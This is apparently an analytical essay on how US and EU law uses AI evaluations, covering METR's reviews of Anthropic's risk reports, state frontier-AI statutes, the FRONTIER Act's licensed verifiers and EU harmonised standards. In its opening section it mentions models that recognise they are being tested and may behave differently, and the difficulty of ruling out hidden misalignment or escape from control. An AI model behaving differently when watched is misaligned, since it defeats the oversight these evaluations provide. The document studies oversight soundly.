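A more basic problem is that a model can be too capable for a test to measure. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tried it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the abilities that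 matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

Tests of this type can therefore show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failure does not show that it is unable to, because the evaluators may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is even harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its main conclusions as judgements of likelihood, for example that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

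In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's opinion of that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but questioned its methods and were not confident that these would detect a higher risk. A finding of low risk is reassuring only if someone has checked that the methods can detect high risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so evidence that METR hadn't seen might have answered some of its doubts.

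METR and Anthropic still disagreed on a related question when METR had more access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR received extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought the company's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If that threshold had been in a statute, the two organisations might have gone to court over whether it applied.

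Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies' claims about this are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone writes standards. Powerful models may arrive before the methods are settled. In the meantime, Cotra thinks companies should manage their own safety practices and slow down where necessary, which leaves the public relying on the companies' judgement.

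### Continuing evaluation or a stable target

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that law should require evaluation throughout a system's use. A benchmark is usually a short test of the model alone, run before deployment. It can show that a model diagnoses practice cases accurately, but not whether patients get fewer wrong diagnoses once doctors start using it. Finding that out requires comparing similar patients treated with and without the model.

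For the dose test, a hospital group could introduce the model in a randomly chosen half of its wards and count dosing errors in every ward. A model that scored 99% might prevent few errors if nurses ignored its advice, while one that scored 96% might still prevent many, because unaided nurses make mistakes too. Ho and colleagues consider current practice a fairer comparison than perfection.

They also want to combine several kinds of evidence, because careful people can disagree about the same system. In a NIST pilot study of seven AI applications, people who tested one application rated a certain risk at 5.00 out of 10, while expert annotators rated it at 3.58. For another application, the annotators saw more risk than the testers did.

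The proposal is "legally grounded" in that US law already requires federal agencies to evaluate their own work. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results against a baseline and explain shortfalls. A White House memorandum from April 2025 directs agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Private buyers may lack this protection. One AI company offered a law school a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of its product, and the school got the clause removed only after last-minute negotiations.

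Ho and colleagues provide some of the best evidence against relying on these duties alone. Under the 1993 Act, agencies learned to choose goals they were sure to meet. The Social Security Administration set a target of 215 days for deciding initial disability claims and planned to use automation to reduce its backlog. Its accuracy measures covered total overpayments and underpayments, but not the automated tools' errors. A duty to evaluate is weak if the organisation being evaluated picks the measures. The White House memorandum is also weak because a later administration can withdraw it.

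Companies can reply that they need stable requirements. A seller that knows the test method and pass mark in advance can design for them, set a price and sign contracts. Under continuing evaluation, a model that was legal in March might have to be withdrawn in September because of how nurses used it. A trial in several hospitals would also cost more than many small companies could afford, and the developer might replace the model before the trial ended.

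The reply is persuasive about the rules but less so about the questions. An exam board can write new questions for every sitting while keeping the same syllabus and adjusting scores for difficulty. A regulation could similarly fix the skill, pass mark, set-up, number of questions and number of attempts, and let the tester replace the questions. The tester would check that a new set was as hard as the old one by giving both to the same models. Monitoring in hospitals could continue after the sale if the regulation stated in advance what results would lead to a withdrawal. Large updates to a model would need a new test, and developers could plan for that cost.

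### What the law could test now

Accuracy on a narrow task is probably the property best suited to a pass mark today, as long as experts agree on the answers and the rule specifies the model version. The risks that most concern lawmakers are harder to test, but a legislature could impose other duties to address them.

| Property | What a test can establish | Suitable legal use now |
|---|---|---|
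| Accuracy on a narrow task, such as calculating doses | An error rate with a known margin | A pass mark |
| Refusal of a listed set of dangerous requests | A refusal rate for those requests, though other wording may get a different reply | A minimum requirement, with a duty to report failures found later |
| Dangerous ability, such as help with chemical weapons | That the ability exists, if the model succeeds | A trigger for safeguards or closer examination |
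| Effect on patients or other users | Whether the model caused an improvement, if there is a comparison group | A condition for continued use |
| Freedom from hidden misalignment | Evidence that competent reviewers may read differently | A duty to investigate and publish the evidence |

If a rule requires costly safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability in testing, the developer has a reason to give the model few attempts, weak tools or vague instructions. The rule would therefore have to specify how hard evaluators must try, perhaps by setting a minimum amount of computing time and expert labour, or let an outside tester repeat the evaluation with a better set-up.

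## Where does United States law already rely on private AI evaluations?

California requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, and Illinois will do the same from 2028. If a company promises in its framework to run a particular evaluation, the state can fine it for not running it. A privately written test can therefore bind the developer that chose it, while its competitors can use a different one. As of December 2026, none of the main state laws on frontier AI named a benchmark or set a score that a model had to reach before release.

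The federal government relied mostly on voluntary commitments, although Congress had a bill before it that would add licensed outside verifiers.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the evaluations | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer | Fines |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Enacted; the framework and audit duties begin in 2028 | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
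| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | The developer | Fines |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, but companies use it voluntarily | The outside verifier | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in Congress | The developer and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies and their auditors | No legal penalty |
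| Federal testing before release | Voluntary | The government has not published the details | No legal penalty |

### The duty to follow one's own framework

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, enacted in 2026 as Public Act 104-0538) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the harm would involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon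 of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, responds to test results, uses outside assessors, and incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Act requires only a description. It does not require a company to adopt any particular standard, and it sets no minimum for how strict the thresholds must be.

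Once a company has published its framework, however, the state can fine it for failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the largest first fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so an injured person would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, which the Act leaves in place.

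Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, before every release, and to restrict access to any model that scores above 75%. The company would break Illinois law if it released a model in 2028 without running the test, or if the model scored 80% and the company released it without restrictions. Scale wrote the test and the developer chose the threshold, but the legislature set the fine for breaking the promise. A rival whose framework never mentioned DualChem could release a model that scored 95% without violating this duty.

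The developer could also raise its threshold from 75% to 90%. The Act requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to wait or ask anyone's permission. It could therefore release the model the day after changing the threshold and explain the change almost a month later. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time of release, so an attentive reader might notice a score above the old threshold.

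This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little. Knowing that the state can enforce every sentence, a lawyer might replace "we will run DualChem before each release" with "we use appropriate chemistry evaluations". Some other rules encourage candour. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a violation, so a safety researcher who knew the company had skipped a promised test could tell the attorney general.

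California imposed this duty before Illinois did. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

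### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law. Beginning in 2028, each developer must hire an auditor every year and may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. It reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

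In the DualChem example, the auditor would check whether the company ran the benchmark before each release and restricted the models that scored above 75%. The auditor would not have to decide whether 75% was a sensible threshold, or test the model itself. If the framework did not specify the number of attempts at each question, one attempt would comply, although ten might reveal much more of the model's dangerous knowledge. A clean audit would show that the company had kept its promises, but a model could still be dangerous if those promises were weak.

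The Illinois Act requires auditors to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established set of professional rules for planning an audit, collecting evidence and reporting the result. The Act does not name any document that sets equivalent rules for frontier AI.

Critics doubt that what AI audits need exists yet. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group, objected in September 2026 that California was creating an auditing regime before the infrastructure to support it existed. David London, its head of state government relations, told MLex that AI standards were still developing through national and international efforts. BSA was criticising California's laws, but its objection applies more strongly to Illinois, where the audits are compulsory. The Institute for Security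 and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objected to a blueprint for federal rules because the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits relied on methods that "do not yet exist".

The objection is weaker against the audits Illinois requires than against audits of how dangerous a model is. Auditors already know how to sample records, interview staff and compare what a company did with what it said it would do. They also have until 2028 to prepare. They will have more trouble with promises that take technical judgement to check. If a company promises a "thorough" attempt to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, two competent auditors could disagree about whether 50 hours of work was enough, and they would have no accepted standard to settle it.

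The first auditors may end up writing that text. If one firm publishes a procedure and others copy it, a court could regard the procedure as "generally accepted", even though no legislature or agency had approved it. Hartford's construction standards for boilers spread in a similar way in the 1880s. But Illinois would give legal weight to whatever the profession accepted at the time, without naming an edition that officials could read beforehand.

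### How federal guidance could become enforceable in Illinois

The Illinois Act provides a second way for a document to become binding. The state's emergency management agency must designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as an alternative way to comply. A developer can then declare that it will follow a designated document instead of the Illinois rules. Illinois treats the developer as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. If the developer fails to meet them, it violates Illinois law, even if the federal document was only advisory.

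To qualify, a document must have rules on reporting critical safety incidents that are at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, though they need not require reports to the state. It must also aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, and require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. NIST's draft guide to running benchmarks would not qualify by itself, because it advises evaluators on how to test models but does not require audits.

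However, the NIST guide could acquire legal force indirectly if a broader federal document referred to it. Suppose the Commerce Department published guidance that required incident reports and audits, and told developers to follow NIST's methods for benchmarks. If Illinois designated the guidance and a developer opted in, the developer could be fined for ignoring those methods. A court might still have to decide whether the word "should" stated a requirement. OSHA lost in *Kennecott Copper* when it turned a private committee's recommendation into an obligation, but an Illinois developer would have agreed to the arrangement and could later withdraw its declaration.

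The Act does not specify whether a designation covers later editions of the same document. If it does, a federal office could change a company's duties in Illinois by revising its guidance, without a vote in the state legislature.

### California's independent verification organisations

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, focuses more on who tests AI than on the tests. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant must show that it is competent and state the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency will publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety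 experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

No developer has to hire an IVO. Under the law's explicit terms, an audit is not a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI model in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also describes the framework as voluntary.

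A voluntary audit could still matter in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could cite the audit to show it had taken care, but the injured person could still try to prove otherwise. Failing to meet an identified standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

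An earlier draft would have given developers much more protection. If a designated private body had certified a model by the time it injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had exercised reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to an official digest preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The enacted law includes neither this presumption nor the California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which appeared in a later draft and still features in some summaries of the law.

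The final version resembles the way courts already treat technical standards. Its main practical effect may be on which evidence courts hear. A judge might previously have excluded an unfamiliar AI audit as irrelevant, but the statute makes such an audit relevant if the auditor followed a standard the agency had identified. The agency's choice of standards could therefore influence lawsuits years before any law requires a developer to meet them.

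Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A March 2026 draft, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), would have required registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" in audits required by state statute. Like the Illinois wording, that phrase would have let the auditing profession decide much of what the law meant.

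Both Californian laws prepare for requirements that do not exist yet. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expected "more required or expected audits". MLex reports that Virginia and Connecticut have also set up working groups and pilot programmes to study auditing and independent verification. A single sentence in a later statute could require a developer to hire an IVO, because the state would already have a list of approved organisations and a record of their methods.

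### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

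The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two private checks. In the first, as in the Illinois audit, a third party would examine each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The federal government would also set minimum requirements for the framework by regulation, which Illinois does not do.

The second check would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. To get a licence, an IVO would submit its benchmarks and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, along with a plan for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if new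 technology made the IVO's methods obsolete.

The bill also gives IVOs a standard for passing a model, but no numerical threshold. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage and no other serious risk. The expected loss is $10 million, so a verifier who only compared expected values would accept the model if its expected benefits were $11 million. A popular model would easily pass that test. A small chance of a disaster that killed millions would be much harder to weigh because no benchmark can reliably measure such a probability, so much would depend on the verifier's judgement.

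The IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of that response. The bill's verification section does not require the developer to accept the recommendations, but the Under Secretary's regulations could make some of them mandatory.

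If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model or its release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Before making the finding behind a final order, the department would have to apply any relevant risk assessment methods the Secretary had already published. A private test could therefore lead to a suspension, but a public official would make the decision, which would help defend the bill against the argument that Congress had given lawmaking power to private companies.

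Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. He argues that licensing verifiers keeps the law flexible, whereas detailed technical standards in a statute could become outdated. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports his argument, since OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark's replacement within months. But developers would find it harder to know in advance what they must do, since two licensed verifiers could judge the same model differently.

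The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. It says that generally applicable laws and rules on a state's own purchases would survive. If Congress passed the bill soon, federal rules might replace the Illinois audit requirement before any auditor had completed a report.

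OpenAI has said it would prefer federal requirements. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that federal policymakers could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information. Following one set of rules would also cost a company less than following separate rules in several states, as with the ASME boiler code.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

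President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed an accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board review the reports. The commitments are voluntary, though NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

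The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. As with an Illinois framework, the auditor judges the company against a standard that the company supplies.

The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety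 auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company would not break the law just by missing these dates, but it could get into legal trouble if it lied about having met them. Illinois prohibits developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, including statements outside the documents the state requires. A false claim that an auditor had approved the company's controls could therefore lead to a fine, even though Illinois never required the company to join the accord.

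The federal government also tests some models before release. A June 2026 executive order lets developers give national security agencies early access to their most capable models for a review of up to 30 days. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release.

But the government has other powers it can use against a model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these actions amount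 to licensing in practice.

The tests remain voluntary, but an export-control order is binding, so a developer that has seen the government remove a competitor's models from the market has a strong reason to cooperate. Because the government has not published its testing framework, outsiders cannot tell what a model must do to satisfy it, or whether a good result would protect a developer from a similar order.

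### How a fixed threshold becomes outdated

The Illinois Act applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate a model's count before training starts, and an auditor can check it against computing records. But the count measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation.

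In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms. A 2026 Illinois law meant to govern the most capable models may therefore miss many of them.

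How many models the Illinois Act misses depends on whether Kaplan's figures count the same training as the Act. The Act counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and other material modifications. A model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its original run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the Act would cover it. The models Kaplan described fall outside the Act if his figures include all of this later training, but some may be covered if the figures include only the original run.

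One model above the threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer under the Act, but its framework would only have to apply to its frontier models. A more efficient model from the same company could be just as capable and escape the requirement. Suppose a developer needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that could help design a chemical weapon, and a year later could produce the same ability with a quarter of the computation, or 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would pose the same danger, but the Act would not require the developer to test for it.

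The state agency can recommend amendments in its annual reports, the first due by 1 January 2029, but the legislature would have to pass them. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and lets the Under Secretary raise it by regulation, but not lower it. The Under Secretary could therefore raise the threshold if ordinary, fairly harmless models began to exceed it, but could not extend it to dangerous models that needed less computation, even though the bill requires the Under Secretary to take advances in algorithms into account.

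The bill's spending thresholds would not solve the problem either, because they apply only to companies that have already trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Congress could instead cover every general-purpose model from a company that spent more than a set amount on AI development. Some harmless models would then need paperwork, but a developer could not escape the law by training a dangerous model more efficiently.

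## How does the EU AI Act give private standards legal effect?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives private standards a more formal role than any American AI law does. The Act sets general requirements, and a seller who follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. But CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies writing the standards, fell so far behind that in July 2026 the EU postponed some of the requirements.

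The Act has different rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models on which many of them run. A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing students. It is also high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside approval, as some medical devices do, or a safety component of one. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have the strictest duties if they pose "systemic risk", which means they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

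| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty on testing | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it | Evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods |
| Who supplies the technical detail | CEN and CENELEC | The experts who drafted the Code of Practice |
| Harmonised standards by October 2026 | One, on quality management | None, and the Commission had not requested any |
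| When the duties apply | December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

### Ten subjects and two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked them to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). On 23 June 2025, the Commission replaced the request with a new one, M/613, which gave them until 31 August, but they missed that deadline too.

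M/613, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and procedures for checking compliance. Where applicable, each standard must include test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". The committee may borrow from international ISO standards only if they are compatible with the Act. It should also avoid chains of references, in which one standard depends on another that depends on a third, as happened in OSHA's proposed rule on combustible dust.

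The committee puts each draft out for public comment, and national members vote on it before publication. The Commission chose to check for itself whether drafts for the AI Act are suitable for citation, though it hires consultants to do this for some other laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*.

Following a cited standard can also let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards, and the AI Act keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI. The wording of a standard may therefore affect who assesses a product, as well as what the assessment covers.

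If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". It can do this only if it doesn't expect to cite a suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable time. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A seller who doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

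The missed deadlines met one of the conditions for using this power. But common specifications were also late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules. Writing them would probably have required much of the same expertise that JTC 21 was struggling to assemble.

### Accuracy without a pass mark

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout its life, but the Act doesn't specify a percentage. The seller must declare the level in the instructions for use. M/613 calls for standards that require sellers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" accuracy, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The seller therefore chooses both the measure and the level, at least initially.

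Under such a standard, the seller of the dose-advice model might choose the share of correct answers as its measure, run the 500 questions using the prescribed method, and print "96%" in the instructions. Hospitals could compare that figure with a competitor's if both sellers had used the same questions and method, but they still wouldn't know whether 96% was appropriate for advising nurses. An outside assessor or a national authority could disagree with the seller about that, and a court might have to settle the dispute.

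The range of products is a good reason to leave the required accuracy level open. One standard may have to cover software that marks exams, matches faces and assesses loan applications, and an error rate that is excellent for one could be dangerous for another. Setting the level also requires value judgements, such as how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject, and standards bodies hesitate to make them.

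M/613 allows for pass marks. Where justified, the standards should provide ways to measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system. Some of these levels would fit naturally in JTC 21's draft on computer vision, software that interprets images.

The request also defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task for which it was designed, and distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible measure. By that definition, the melanoma app that always answers "no" would be inaccurate. A standard that follows M/613 should require the app's seller to report a more useful measure, such as the share of melanomas the app finds.

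Each harmonised standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. If the accuracy standard explained only how to measure accuracy, the annex should state that the standard does not determine what level is appropriate. The seller of the 96% model could then rely on the presumption for its method of measurement, but the authorities could still challenge the level. If the annex were vague, the seller could argue that following the measurement procedure was enough to comply.

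Article 15 separately requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations such as measurement institutes. A benchmark developed this way would have no legal effect by itself, but could gain it if a harmonised standard or common specification required its use. The benchmark would then be harder to replace. M/613 requires references to other documents to be clear and specific, so a standard would probably have to name one version of the benchmark. If a standard had named SWE-bench Verified in 2025, it would have needed a revision and a new citation within about a year.

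### The first standard with legal effect

EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to design, test, document and monitor its products. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and announced its publication later that month (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It had no legal effect until 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it (Digital Policy Alert). Before then, a company that followed the standard was not presumed to comply with the Act.

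The citation still has little practical effect, because the duty to have a quality management system does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It mainly lets companies prepare with more confidence that authorities will accept their work.

EN 18286, a quality management standard, applies to companies in any sector and is closer to audit criteria than to an AI evaluation. An assessor could use it to check whether the seller of the dose-advice model had a testing procedure and kept proper records. If the records showed that the model scored 80%, the standard alone would not determine whether that was good enough.

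As of 10 July 2026, the standards that come closer to testing an AI system were further behind (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, 2026).

| Subject | Draft | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public comment until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public comment until 30 July |
| Record-keeping | prEN 18229-1 | Public comment until 20 August |
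| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Committee revising the draft before a new vote |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Public comment expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Public comment expected in September |

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay them as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. It argued that companies lacked the standards and guidance they needed, and that member states had been slow to appoint authorities and approve assessors. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission estimated the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, because it considered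 the amendments technical.

The Commission wanted the rules' start dates to depend on when standards or other compliance tools were available. Once it had confirmed that they were, the rules would have applied six months later to the uses listed in the Act and 12 months later to AI in regulated products. The latest start dates would have been 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

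Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this mechanism and fixed those two dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. They adopted the amendments as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July. Besides providing certainty, fixed dates remove an incentive to delay the standards. Under the Commission's plan, finishing the standards early would have brought the rules into force early, so a company whose engineers sat on the committee would have had a reason to work slowly.

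The EU could legally have kept the original date, because a seller can prove compliance without a harmonised standard. But each seller would have had to work out what "appropriate" accuracy meant and defend its answer, which would have been hardest for small companies. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules to wait for standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications groups asked for a full year after the standards were ready. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay, and other campaigners questioned whether it was needed.

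The EU's data-protection authorities supported the aim of making the Act easier to implement but objected to several of the proposed changes. They opposed the Commission's plan to stop registering certain systems that sellers had judged not to be high-risk. Such a judgement exempts a system from Article 15, and the register lets outsiders see which sellers have made that judgement. The final regulation kept the registration requirement but simplified it. The authorities also opposed weakening the duty to train staff in AI, and wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias.

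The postponement may affect some products long after the new dates. If a seller lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling that type and model until it makes a significant change to the design. A hiring tool that first went on sale to private employers in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2030 without having met Article 15. Under the original timetable, the seller would have had to launch it before August 2026 to qualify for this exemption. Companies that often redesign their systems will lose the exemption sooner.

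The standards could be late again. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first new deadline, and the Commission may have to extend or replace it. Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to request further standards for products covered by both the AI Act and other product laws. These must build on AI standards cited in the Official Journal, most of which do not exist yet. The Commission has proposed reforms to speed up European standard-setting, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). If the reforms come too late for JTC 21, lawmakers will have to postpone the rules again or enforce them without most of the standards.

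### Standardised tests for general-purpose models

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The category may therefore include many of the Claude models that Kaplan described as using fewer than 10²⁶. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation because of its abilities, and can amend the threshold as algorithms improve. These powers let the EU respond to efficiency gains that could leave the Illinois law outdated.

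The reference to "standardised protocols" is harder to apply. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on general-purpose models, so developers had no official European test method to follow. The meaning of "state of the art" also changes as testing methods improve. Suppose a developer runs DualChem with one attempt at each question, and leading evaluators later find that ten attempts with better tools reveal much more of a model's dangerous knowledge. The Commission could argue that a single attempt no longer satisfies Article 55, even though no legislature or standards body has changed the text. This keeps the duty up to date, but a developer may not learn exactly what it requires until a regulator objects.

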